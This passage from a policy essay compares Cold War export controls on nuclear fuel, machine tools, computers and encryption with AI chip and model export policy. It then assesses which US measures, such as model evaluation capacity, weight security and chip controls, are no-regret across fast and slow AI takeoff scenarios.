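The White House memo to President Ford, *Expansion of the Production of Enriched Uranium* (1975), shows that officials wanted to demonstrate that America would remain the "free world's supplier". But the government accepted no new enrichment orders for about five years. A 1979 paper from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, reported that German and Spanish customers had dropped four contracts, though they had also cancelled or delayed the reactors involved. That same year, NRC staff reported that Europeans saw American policy as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive" and might rely less on the United States. The last of the three old government plants stopped enriching uranium in 2013, leaving only one large commercial enrichment plant operating in the United States,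 which belonged to Urenco.

The halt hurt American business more than it hurt non-proliferation, because the new suppliers eventually enforced similar rules. Public Citizen reports that Dutch opposition delayed Urenco's uranium sale to Brazil, then under military rule, until Brazil accepted IAEA safeguards. A partner that leaves an American AI company for a Chinese open model is unlikely to face similar conditions.

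### Did civilian nuclear help spread the bomb?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to test whether such assistance spreads nuclear weapons. He found that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help such as training scientists and supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann therefore concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

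*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) examines a more dangerous kind of help, which Kroenig calls sensitive assistance: transfers of bomb designs or of the technology for making weapons material. Three of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000 had received it (China, Israel and Pakistan). France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona and gave it a weapon design, and Israel had a bomb by 1967. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for help, received none, and never built a bomb.

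Recipients also passed the help on. The Soviet Union assisted China from 1958 to 1960, China assisted Pakistan from 1981 to 1986, and Pakistan then supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kroenig argues that foreign help saves a country years of trial and error and gives other countries less time to object.

Miller asks a narrower question, whether countries with nuclear power programmes are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. His data run from 1954 to 2000, and each observation is one country in one year (a country-year). Multiplying each annual rate by the number of country-years it covers gives the number of weapons programmes that the rate is based on.

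| Situation | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with an operating reactor started weapons programmes slightly less often than countries without one. Counting reactors under construction as well reverses the result, but the higher rate depends on only four programmes, including Iran's, which began after its reactor project had stopped. Once Miller accounts for national wealth and industry, having a reactor operating or under construction raises the odds of seeking weapons by 40 per cent, but the effect is not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven.

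Fifteen programmes are too few to rule out a moderate effect, as Miller acknowledges, but they make a large one unlikely. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had nuclear power programmes and never pursued weapons. Among the countries that did pursue weapons, four of the nine with a power programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one.

Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller leaves out research reactors, although India's plutonium came from one. In both studies, the effect of nuclear help is also hard to separate from motive, since a government that wants a bomb has more reason to seek help. Kroenig found in other work that countries tend to give sensitive help to states that share an enemy with them, and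 those states have stronger reasons to want a bomb.

Kroenig's cases suggest that the type of nuclear help matters most. The riskiest exports gave buyers the means to make weapons material. The closest equivalents in AI are frontier weights, training methods and large clusters that buyers own. Miller's explanation of why nuclear power programmes seldom led to weapons supports selling AI as a service instead. Power programmes attract inspectors and spies, and sanctions can interrupt their fuel supply. When he wrote, 31 countries had operating nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

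In one of his cases, the CIA found no identifiable nuclear weapons programme in Iraq in 1983 and thought that getting a bomb by the 1990s would depend on Iraq importing a reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely in secret. Officials who watch only the American-run data centres in a partner country could similarly miss an AI training programme elsewhere.

### CoCom

While the United States exported reactors, it also coordinated an embargo. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in 1950. It was based on an agreement among governments rather than a treaty, and it eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It maintained three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with military uses. Each government wrote the lists into its own law and enforced them itself.

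A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, and any other member could veto the request. These exceptions allowed some trade during quieter periods. The United States requested many in the 1970s but, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, adopted a no-exceptions policy toward the Soviet Union.

Allies accepted the shared lists more readily than the additional restrictions Washington wanted. During the Korean War, CoCom adopted tighter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra controls in 1957 because it wanted to trade with China. The worst quarrel came in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. His order covered foreign subsidiaries of American companies and foreign firms using American technology under licence. The British and French governments told companies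 to fulfil their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions that November.

CoCom depended on exporters to describe their goods honestly. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, shipped computer-controlled machines for cutting ship propellers to a shipyard in Leningrad. The Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The export papers described a simpler machine that CoCom allowed. A former employee of a trading company involved reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials at first accepted the company's denials. The scandal became public in 1987, and in 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from the American market for three years.

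American officials blamed the machines for making Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track. The size of the damage is disputed because the submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived. CoCom had no inspectors who could visit the shipyard, and nobody could switch the machines off once they were there.

CoCom closed in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and included Russia, but its members cannot veto one another's sales.

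### Computers that outgrew their limits

In January 1996 the Clinton administration began sorting countries into four tiers for exports of high-performance computers. Close allies could buy almost anything. A large middle group needed a licence only for very fast machines. A third tier, which included China, India, Israel and Russia, faced lower limits, with the lowest for military buyers. A few states, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. The Framework for AI Diffusion later sorted countries in much the same way.

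Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Civilian buyers in the third tier could at first buy machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The government raised that limit to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002:

log₂(190,000 ÷ 7,000) ≈ 4.8 doublings in 6 years, or one about every 15 months

Without these increases, exporters would soon have needed licences for ordinary business servers. A speed limit is useful only if it is above what foreigners can easily buy and below what the dangerous work requires, and by the late 1990s that range was shrinking. Buyers could also link many permitted machines into a more powerful cluster. In 2006 the government stopped using MTOPS because the unit no longer measured modern computers well.

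The controls still had some effect. In 1998 IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally selling computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and agreed to pay $8.5 million, though the laboratory already had the computers.

### The end of encryption controls

The controls on encryption had even less to hold on to, because the product was software. Until the end of 1996 the United States classified strong encryption as a munition. American companies could generally export mass-market products only with short keys, typically 40 bits, while their customers at home could use 128 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 128-bit key takes

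2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶

times as long to find. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used about 250 linked computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The exported products could therefore barely protect a bank transfer, and foreign companies had an obvious reason to write stronger ones.

Export controls on encryption code also failed. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Supporters later printed its source code in a book, which they could legally export, and programmers overseas scanned it back into computers. Woodward and Rogoyski also credit academic publication and industry pressure with defeating the controls. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export strong encryption to most customers after a technical review.

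Weakened encryption remained in products after the export policy ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys. A government that requires companies to sell foreigners a less secure product can end up exposing its own citizens to the same weakness.

### Five comparisons with AI

The table compares these goods with the main things that AI companies export.

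| Good | Can officials count it? | Can buyers copy it? | Can buyers convert it to a forbidden use? | Can the seller cut it off? | Can buyers replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors and fuel | Yes, by weight | No | Yes, with a reprocessing plant | When the next fuel is due | After several years |
| Machine tools | Yes, if the papers are honest | Slowly | At once | Only spares and service | Often, from another country |
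| 1990s computers | Yes, until buyers link small ones | With a capable industry | At once | Only upgrades and support | Within a few years |
| Encryption software | No | Perfectly | At once | No | Easily |
| AI chips | Yes, except smuggled ones | Only with advanced factories | Often, depending on size and network | Only if an American company runs them | Slowly, with weaker chips |
| Published model weights | No | Perfectly | By retraining | No | With another open model |
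| Access to a hosted model | Yes, by account and use | Partly, by distillation | By getting round safeguards | Within hours | With a weaker open model |

Published weights are most like encryption software, because no one can recall either once it is released. The comparison is weaker for very large models, which need expensive chips to run, while almost any computer could run the encryption program PGP. Chips are more like machine tools or reactors. Access to a hosted model has no close Cold War equivalent. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that CoCom restricted machines and blueprints, while the June 2026 order restricted a running service.

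### What carries over

Conditions work best when they are agreed before delivery. India already had its reactor when its suppliers demanded stricter terms, and the United States had more success imposing conditions on countries still waiting for a reprocessing plant. Both cases support settling any limits on AI training before the chips go to Qatar or the Emirates.

The enrichment halt shows that a supplier can become unreliable without meaning to threaten anyone. American AI companies could do the same if they promised foreign customers more inference than their chips and power could provide. They would probably serve domestic users and their own research first, as the commission served every domestic utility. Partners would then look for other suppliers, even if Washington never ordered a cut-off. Companies can reduce this risk by reserving capacity for foreign contracts or selling less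 than they expect to have.

Officials also need to review computing limits regularly. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets a limit equal to about 300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the speed of the best chips doubled every two years, about 38 of them would reach that limit after six years. BIS could reasonably keep the limit fixed if that much computing was still dangerous, but it would have to check whether it was. The rule does count linked data centres together, which deals with a loophole that weakened the computer controls.

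CoCom's history suggests that allies are more likely to enforce controls they helped to write, but that agreement is not enough without inspections. A written promise about how a partner uses 100,000 chips is not much better than Toshiba Machine's export papers unless someone can inspect the site.

### Where the comparison breaks down

IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium, and a missing kilogram shows up as a gap in the accounts. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but computing leaves no similar evidence, so to learn what the chips did last month they would need records that the operator could delete or falsify. AI safeguards would therefore depend on tamper-resistant logs or continuous monitoring, neither of which has nuclear accounting's decades of practice.

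Most governments also did not want nuclear weapons, and many decided they would make their country less safe. But nearly every government wants more capable AI, because a model that can help plan a cyberattack can also help run a hospital. Miller's finding that few civilian nuclear programmes turned into weapons programmes is therefore weak evidence that few AI customers will try to train powerful models.

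The largest difference between nuclear technology and AI is the speed of change. Israel took about nine years to build a bomb after French help began, and nuclear suppliers took four years after India's test to publish common guidelines. Governments can learn from their mistakes at a similar pace if AI improves gradually, but they would not have time to do so in a fast takeoff.

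## Which moves are close to no-regret

Because a fast takeoff would leave little time to learn from mistakes, governments should start now on measures that are worth having in any scenario. A no-regret move is worth making in every scenario considered, while a low-regret move is a small net loss in some. Several researchers have published lists of such moves for the United States.

### The published lists

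Sullivan and Feldman name priorities that hold across most of their eight worlds. The first three are compute and the energy to run it, robotics and advanced manufacturing, and a scientific and industrial base of research, talent and factories. The rest are managing the risks of accidents and misuse, spreading American systems abroad, and working with allies. These are areas for investment rather than specific measures, and Sullivan and Feldman accept that their importance varies from world to world.

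Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are much more specific. Tim Fist and Saif Khan, of the Institute for Progress, wrote the list with Tao Burga, Arthur Tellis, Ben Schifman, Jonah Weinbaum and Olivia Scharfman to prepare the United States for AI that automates AI research. They are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, so they recommend only measures that meet five criteria:

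- They target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
- They do not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries.
- They do not create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

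The 23 recommendations cover seven areas: transparency, state capacity, risk management, verification, resilience, competition with China, and diplomacy. The main ones include more money for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, and guidelines that set thresholds for unacceptable risk. The group also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools, better protection for model weights, more electricity, and talks with China. Verification means technology that lets rival governments check how each other's chips are used without seeing confidential data. The group estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on it.

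The RAND paper *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six archetypal national strategies and ends with several no-regret steps as the foundations of a comprehensive one. Mazarr and Agachi argue that plans focused on AI technology do not fully address the challenge AI poses to the country. Mazarr makes a similar argument in a separate work, summarised in RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*, where his steps include building AI competence in government, spreading AI skills through society and cutting bureaucracy.

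The lists agree most clearly on government expertise. Fist and colleagues want a larger testing body, Mazarr wants competence across the public sector, and Sarma and colleagues count the ability to evaluate models among the investments worth making on any timeline. Sarma's team also includes forums for international coordination, which fits the other lists' emphasis on risk management. Sullivan and Feldman agree with Fist's group about energy and domestic compute but differ on foreign sales. Sullivan and Feldman treat these sales as a lasting priority, while Fist's group mainly tries not to obstruct them.

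Neither group recommends a crash programme or the open release of frontier models for every scenario. The agreement is only modest evidence, because all these authors are part of the same American policy debate and most assume the United States should stay ahead.

### Testing the defensive moves

We assess each candidate move on whether it would help in a fast takeoff, whether it would help in a slow one, whether the government can reverse it, and what would be lost if it turns out to be unnecessary.

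#### Evaluation, security and resilience

Government capacity to evaluate models holds up best across these scenarios. In a fast takeoff, it gives officials a chance to notice a danger before a model spreads. In a slow one, the evaluators can advise agencies on what to buy and help companies fix weaknesses. Fist and colleagues propose 184 staff and at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which Congress could cut later. They also want CAISI to post staff inside AI companies, which would give earlier warnings but might make them too sympathetic to the companies.

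Security for weights is nearly as good. Fist's group says well-resourced states can already steal weights, and a thief who took a model that could automate AI research could use it to train better ones. If progress is slow, security still protects valuable property, though less so if rivals can distil the model anyway. The group wants guidelines for the top two levels on RAND's security scale and a government facility to test them. RAND estimates that a small prototype would cost $37 million to $50 million and an enterprise-scale version $277 million to $345 million. Ten years of CAISI funding and one large facility would cost

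10 × $84 million + $345 million ≈ $1.2 billion

That is about 0.2 per cent of the $650 billion that the four largest American cloud and platform companies planned to spend in 2026. Securing a company's own research clusters would cost far more, because strict access rules slow researchers. The strictest rules therefore make sense only for the few models whose theft would matter most.

Defences against hacking and disease also help in every scenario, because attackers will eventually get capable models. Fist and colleagues propose giving defenders of critical infrastructure free AI tools and computing power to repair open-source software, and spending $80 million a year on early detection of pathogens. They suggest that better-secured software might have made the June 2026 restrictions on Fable unnecessary. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger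 and Mueller, 2026) also presents resilience as a way to deter conflict without disrupting American progress.

#### Chips and the tools that make them

Enforcement against chip smuggling is low-regret. The proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are, and Fist's group argues that this could allow more sales to allies. If AI progress is slow, the main downsides are compliance work and distrust among buyers.

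The benefit depends on closing other gaps. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 interview, roughly estimates that China has the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100s in chips of its own design and can use almost another million through data centres abroad, compared with more than 30 million in the United States. The 140,000 chips that Egan's source thought were smuggled in 2024 would add noticeably to China's total. But Washington has approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 to China, so customs officers could be stopping chips that Chinese companies can buy legally in another form.

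Controls on chipmaking tools are a harder case. The proposed MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuits using deep ultraviolet light. China already owns at least 340 deep-ultraviolet machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, and imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, according to ChinaTalk. If these estimates cover the same machines, none wears out and China builds no substitutes, a complete halt to imports would leave China with

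- 340 machines instead of 430 after one year, or 21 per cent fewer
- 340 machines instead of 790 after five years, or 57 per cent fewer.

The controls would therefore do little in a takeoff that began in 2027 and much more in one that began in the 2030s. Nick Brown, the think-tank researcher ChinaTalk interviewed, bases his case on the longer timeline. He thinks China could approach parity in AI chipmaking within a decade if imports continue.

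If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, the controls would be costly. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, used in cars and household electronics, and it could not expand that production without new machines. The Dutch company ASML earned 19 per cent of its revenue from China in the first nine months of 2026, and such sales pay for research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. Local suppliers' share of China's tool market has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter.

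Congress could repeal the law, but it could not make Chinese factories return to foreign suppliers. These controls are a bet on a takeoff several years away. They are a better bet if allies join willingly, but Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the Dutch foreign minister has said his government is focused on stopping the bill.

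#### Power and data centres

More electricity is most useful in a slow takeoff, because factories, homes and vehicles can use it if data centres do not. Fist and colleagues cite projections that data centres will use 9 to 17 per cent of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 per cent in 2024. But new transmission lines take about ten years to plan, permit and build, so a line proposed today would not be ready for a takeoff before the mid-2030s. The quickest way to help would be to let new power plants and data centres connect sooner if they agree to cut back when the grid is congested.

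Local opposition is the other constraint. Most Americans in a recent Gallup poll opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 14 states are considering a statewide moratorium. Fist's group would create special zones only where communities opt in and receive guaranteed benefits. Developers would pay for new generation and grid upgrades, so households would not have to pay for them if demand never arrived. The policy is low-regret under those conditions, but could otherwise cause a backlash that stops construction.

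#### Published rules and talks with China

Published rules for withholding models would let officials act faster in an emergency and reassure foreign customers the rest of the time. Fist and colleagues propose narrower thresholds that would lead companies to consider moving researchers and compute from automated AI research to safety work, defence and the spread of existing AI. These thresholds would not determine which foreigners may use a model, so Washington would need separate rules for that. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions a related project on independent assessment and published criteria for "trusted partners". Developers could design models to fall just under a threshold. Officials can revise the rules after giving notice, and an emergency power that expires quickly would cover dangers the rules had missed.

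An incident channel would let Washington and Beijing warn each other about an AI accident or ask whether an attack was deliberate. It takes officials' time, and either side can suspend it. It might prevent a war in a fast takeoff and would help clear up occasional misunderstandings in a slow one. Fist's group wants the dialogue that began in September 2026 to cover common risk guidelines and verification as well. The channel is no-regret only if Washington doesn't make other concessions to get it, such as looser chip controls, which would have to be assessed separately.

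### Moves that need a forecast to be right

Unrestricted chip exports make sense if AI spreads gradually. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to AGI. But even a supporter of this view could want limits on the largest sales, because most chips sold in 2027 would still be running in 2031. A government that allows unlimited exports has to be confident that no fast takeoff will begin before the early 2030s. It also needs chips to be plentiful, because during a shortage each chip sold abroad leaves one fewer at home.

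Openly releasing a frontier model makes sense only if AI's capabilities are bounded, rivals could soon copy the model anyway, and independent tests show that it adds little danger. A government that misjudged any of these conditions could not undo the release.

Washington can use partners' dependence to coerce them only if they have no adequate substitute, which is most likely when AI is advancing fast and catching up is hard. Even then, coercion is justified only in a real emergency, because Washington can restore access within hours but a partner's trust takes longer to rebuild.

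A state-run crash programme fits World One, where superintelligence is within reach, copying is hard and China is racing. Sullivan and Feldman see little need for one in World Two, where China is not racing, and they think a single national champion would add little security in World Three, where rivals copy quickly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a form of deterrence in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. If they are right, a visible crash programme might provoke an attack before it produced anything.

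Keeping the best models from all foreigners indefinitely makes sense if those models offer a decisive advantage and foreigners can't get anything similar elsewhere. Even then, Sullivan and Feldman would give trusted allies secure access in World Two, where only the United States is at the frontier. A ban is easy to lift, but customers who have switched suppliers may not return.

### Results

The table puts the defensive moves first, roughly from the safest to the most dependent on a forecast.

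| Move | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Can Washington reverse it? | Cost if unneeded or mistaken | Verdict, or condition it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to evaluate models | Early warning | Better advice and purchasing | Yes | About $84 million a year | No-regret |
| Defences against hacking and disease | High value | High value | Mostly | Low, because ordinary attacks and epidemics also happen | No-regret |
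| Incident channel with China | High value | Small value | Yes | Officials' time | No-regret if Washington makes no other concession for it |
| Security for weights | Very high value | Moderate, less if copying is easy | Yes | Hundreds of millions of dollars, and slower research | No-regret for the few most capable models |
| Published rules for withholding | Quicker decisions | More trust from customers | Yes, with notice | Less freedom of action | Low-regret with a short emergency power |
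| Enforcement against smuggling | High value if other gaps close | Small value | Yes | Compliance work and wary buyers | Low-regret |
| Domestic power and data centres | Moderate, because much arrives late | High value | No, but power has other uses | Idle sites and local anger | Low-regret if developers pay |
| Controls on chipmaking tools | Little in 2027, much in the 2030s | Probably a net loss | The law, but not lost customers | Scarcer chips and faster Chinese substitution | Takeoff some years away, and allies willing to join |
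| Unrestricted chip sales | Very harmful | Pays well | No | A rival's training cluster | No fast takeoff while the chips last, and plentiful supply |
| Open release at the frontier | Possibly catastrophic | Pays if copying is easy | No | Permanent spread of a dangerous model | Bounded AI, easy copying and a passed safety test |
| Dependence as coercion | Pays once | Drives partners away | Access, but not trust | Lost customers and leverage | No substitute, and a real emergency |
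| State-run crash programme | Pays in World One | Wasteful | Only partly | Large sums, and a race or sabotage | Superintelligence near, copying hard and China racing |
| Blanket withholding | May pay if copying is hard | Loses sales | Yes, but customers may not return | Revenue and goodwill | A decisive advantage with no foreign equivalent |

The two groups differ mostly in size and reversibility. The government can begin an evaluation programme with a modest budget and expand it as evidence arrives. A half-built crash programme or a partly published model gives it less chance to learn.

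### Combinations that support each other

Hosting model weights at home works better with published access rules. Domestic hosting lets Washington cut off foreign customers, and with published rules those customers know what would lead to a cutoff, so they have less reason to build a backup. The weights also need to be secure, because Washington cannot withhold a model from a rival that has already stolen it.

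Published rules also need evaluators. A threshold for hacking ability is useless if the government can't measure that ability, and evaluators have less influence if nobody has decided what happens after a bad result. Resilience helps too. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese and open models are about eight months behind the American frontier. If withholding a dangerous model keeps it out of attackers' hands for eight months, the delay is valuable only if defenders use it to repair software.

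Compute controls support measures against distillation. According to Fist's group, a small Chinese model gains less from a large American one than a bigger model would, so limiting China's chips also limits what its developers can learn from American models' answers. The group cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. That estimate may be too high, because it comes from companies that would benefit from the policy and because Chinese developers have made advances of their own.

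Ample domestic electricity supports foreign sales, because an American company can promise inference to a foreign hospital with more confidence if it has enough power for its own research.

### Combinations that conflict

The clearest conflict is between promising a partner sovereignty and keeping the power to suspend its service. A foreign government told that it owns its AI infrastructure will not expect an American company to be able to suspend it. Even location checks may look like a first step towards remote control. Washington could avoid the contradiction by stating, for each part of a deal, who runs it and on what grounds an American operator could suspend customers. Partners would find this less attractive than a promise of full ownership, but more credible.

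Tool controls conflict with alliance-building if Washington imposes them on allies. Under the Senate version of the MATCH Act, the government would have 150 days to negotiate with allies, with a possible 90-day extension. If talks failed and further delay threatened national security, Commerce would have to restrict foreign manufacturers' equipment. Washington would then be coercing the Netherlands while asking allies to trust its clouds and adopt its access rules. Controls agreed with allies would take more time to put in place but would probably last longer.

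Openly releasing frontier models cancels most of the value of withholding and securing them, because nobody needs to steal a published model. Openly releasing older models that pass safety tests doesn't have this problem. Unrestricted chip sales similarly undermine efforts to catch smugglers and keep most compute in the country.

A crash programme would undermine talks with China, because Beijing would have little reason to believe assurances about restraint while Washington was assembling a secret national project. Talks can coexist with ordinary chip controls, though not comfortably. China denounced the three export-control measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), yet the two governments opened their AI dialogue about two months later.

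### Objections to the label

A measure that is easy for a government to adopt can still provoke a rival. Beijing might answer tool controls by restricting rare earths, as ChinaTalk's guests discuss, though Brown thinks gradual controls would be less likely to cause that. Security measures can also alarm a rival, because hardened data centres look much the same whether they protect a commercial model or a bid for dominance. On Hendrycks and colleagues' account of deterrence, a rival might act early if it feared losing the ability to sabotage them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Explaining security measures to Beijing in advance would be an easy way to offer assurance, though it would not remove the danger.

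Political capital is also scarce. Even if each of the twenty-three measures is cheap, adopting them all takes a lot of political capital if most need a new law, a budget or a senior official's attention. The Senate's defence bill already contains the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the administration had engaged with lawmakers on these bills but had not endorsed them. No bill in that package funds CAISI, which needs money every year and has no scandal to draw attention to it. A government that can get only a few measures adopted should therefore start with evaluation capacity, which improves later decisions, and with long projects such as power lines. It loses little by adding a rule on access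 later.

Industry interests affect what gets onto these lists. The commission behind Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) includes people from Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, Anthropic and Salesforce, all of which would gain from some version of American AI leadership. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that many American policies, including export controls, implicitly subsidise the domestic AI industry. A measure that helps companies may still serve the public, but its supporters should be able to say who pays if it fails. For data centres, developers rather than households should pay for grid upgrades. Publicly funded testers who can delay a company's product are harder to explain as a favour to industry, although large companies can handle testing more easily than small ones.

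Whether a move counts as no-regret also depends on which country is judging it. The American lists treat a longer American lead as a benefit in nearly every scenario. A Dutch official who worries about ASML, or an Indian official who expects to buy chips from whoever will sell them, would rate export controls on chipmaking tools quite differently. The Cipher Brief argues that even for the United States, a strategy of denial misreads the competition, because no single threshold in AI confers a decisive advantage, and that export controls are becoming less effective. The shorter timelines give some reason to doubt this forecast. Software repairs, disease detection and an incident channel can go ahead without settling the dispute, and they benefit other countries as well as the United States.
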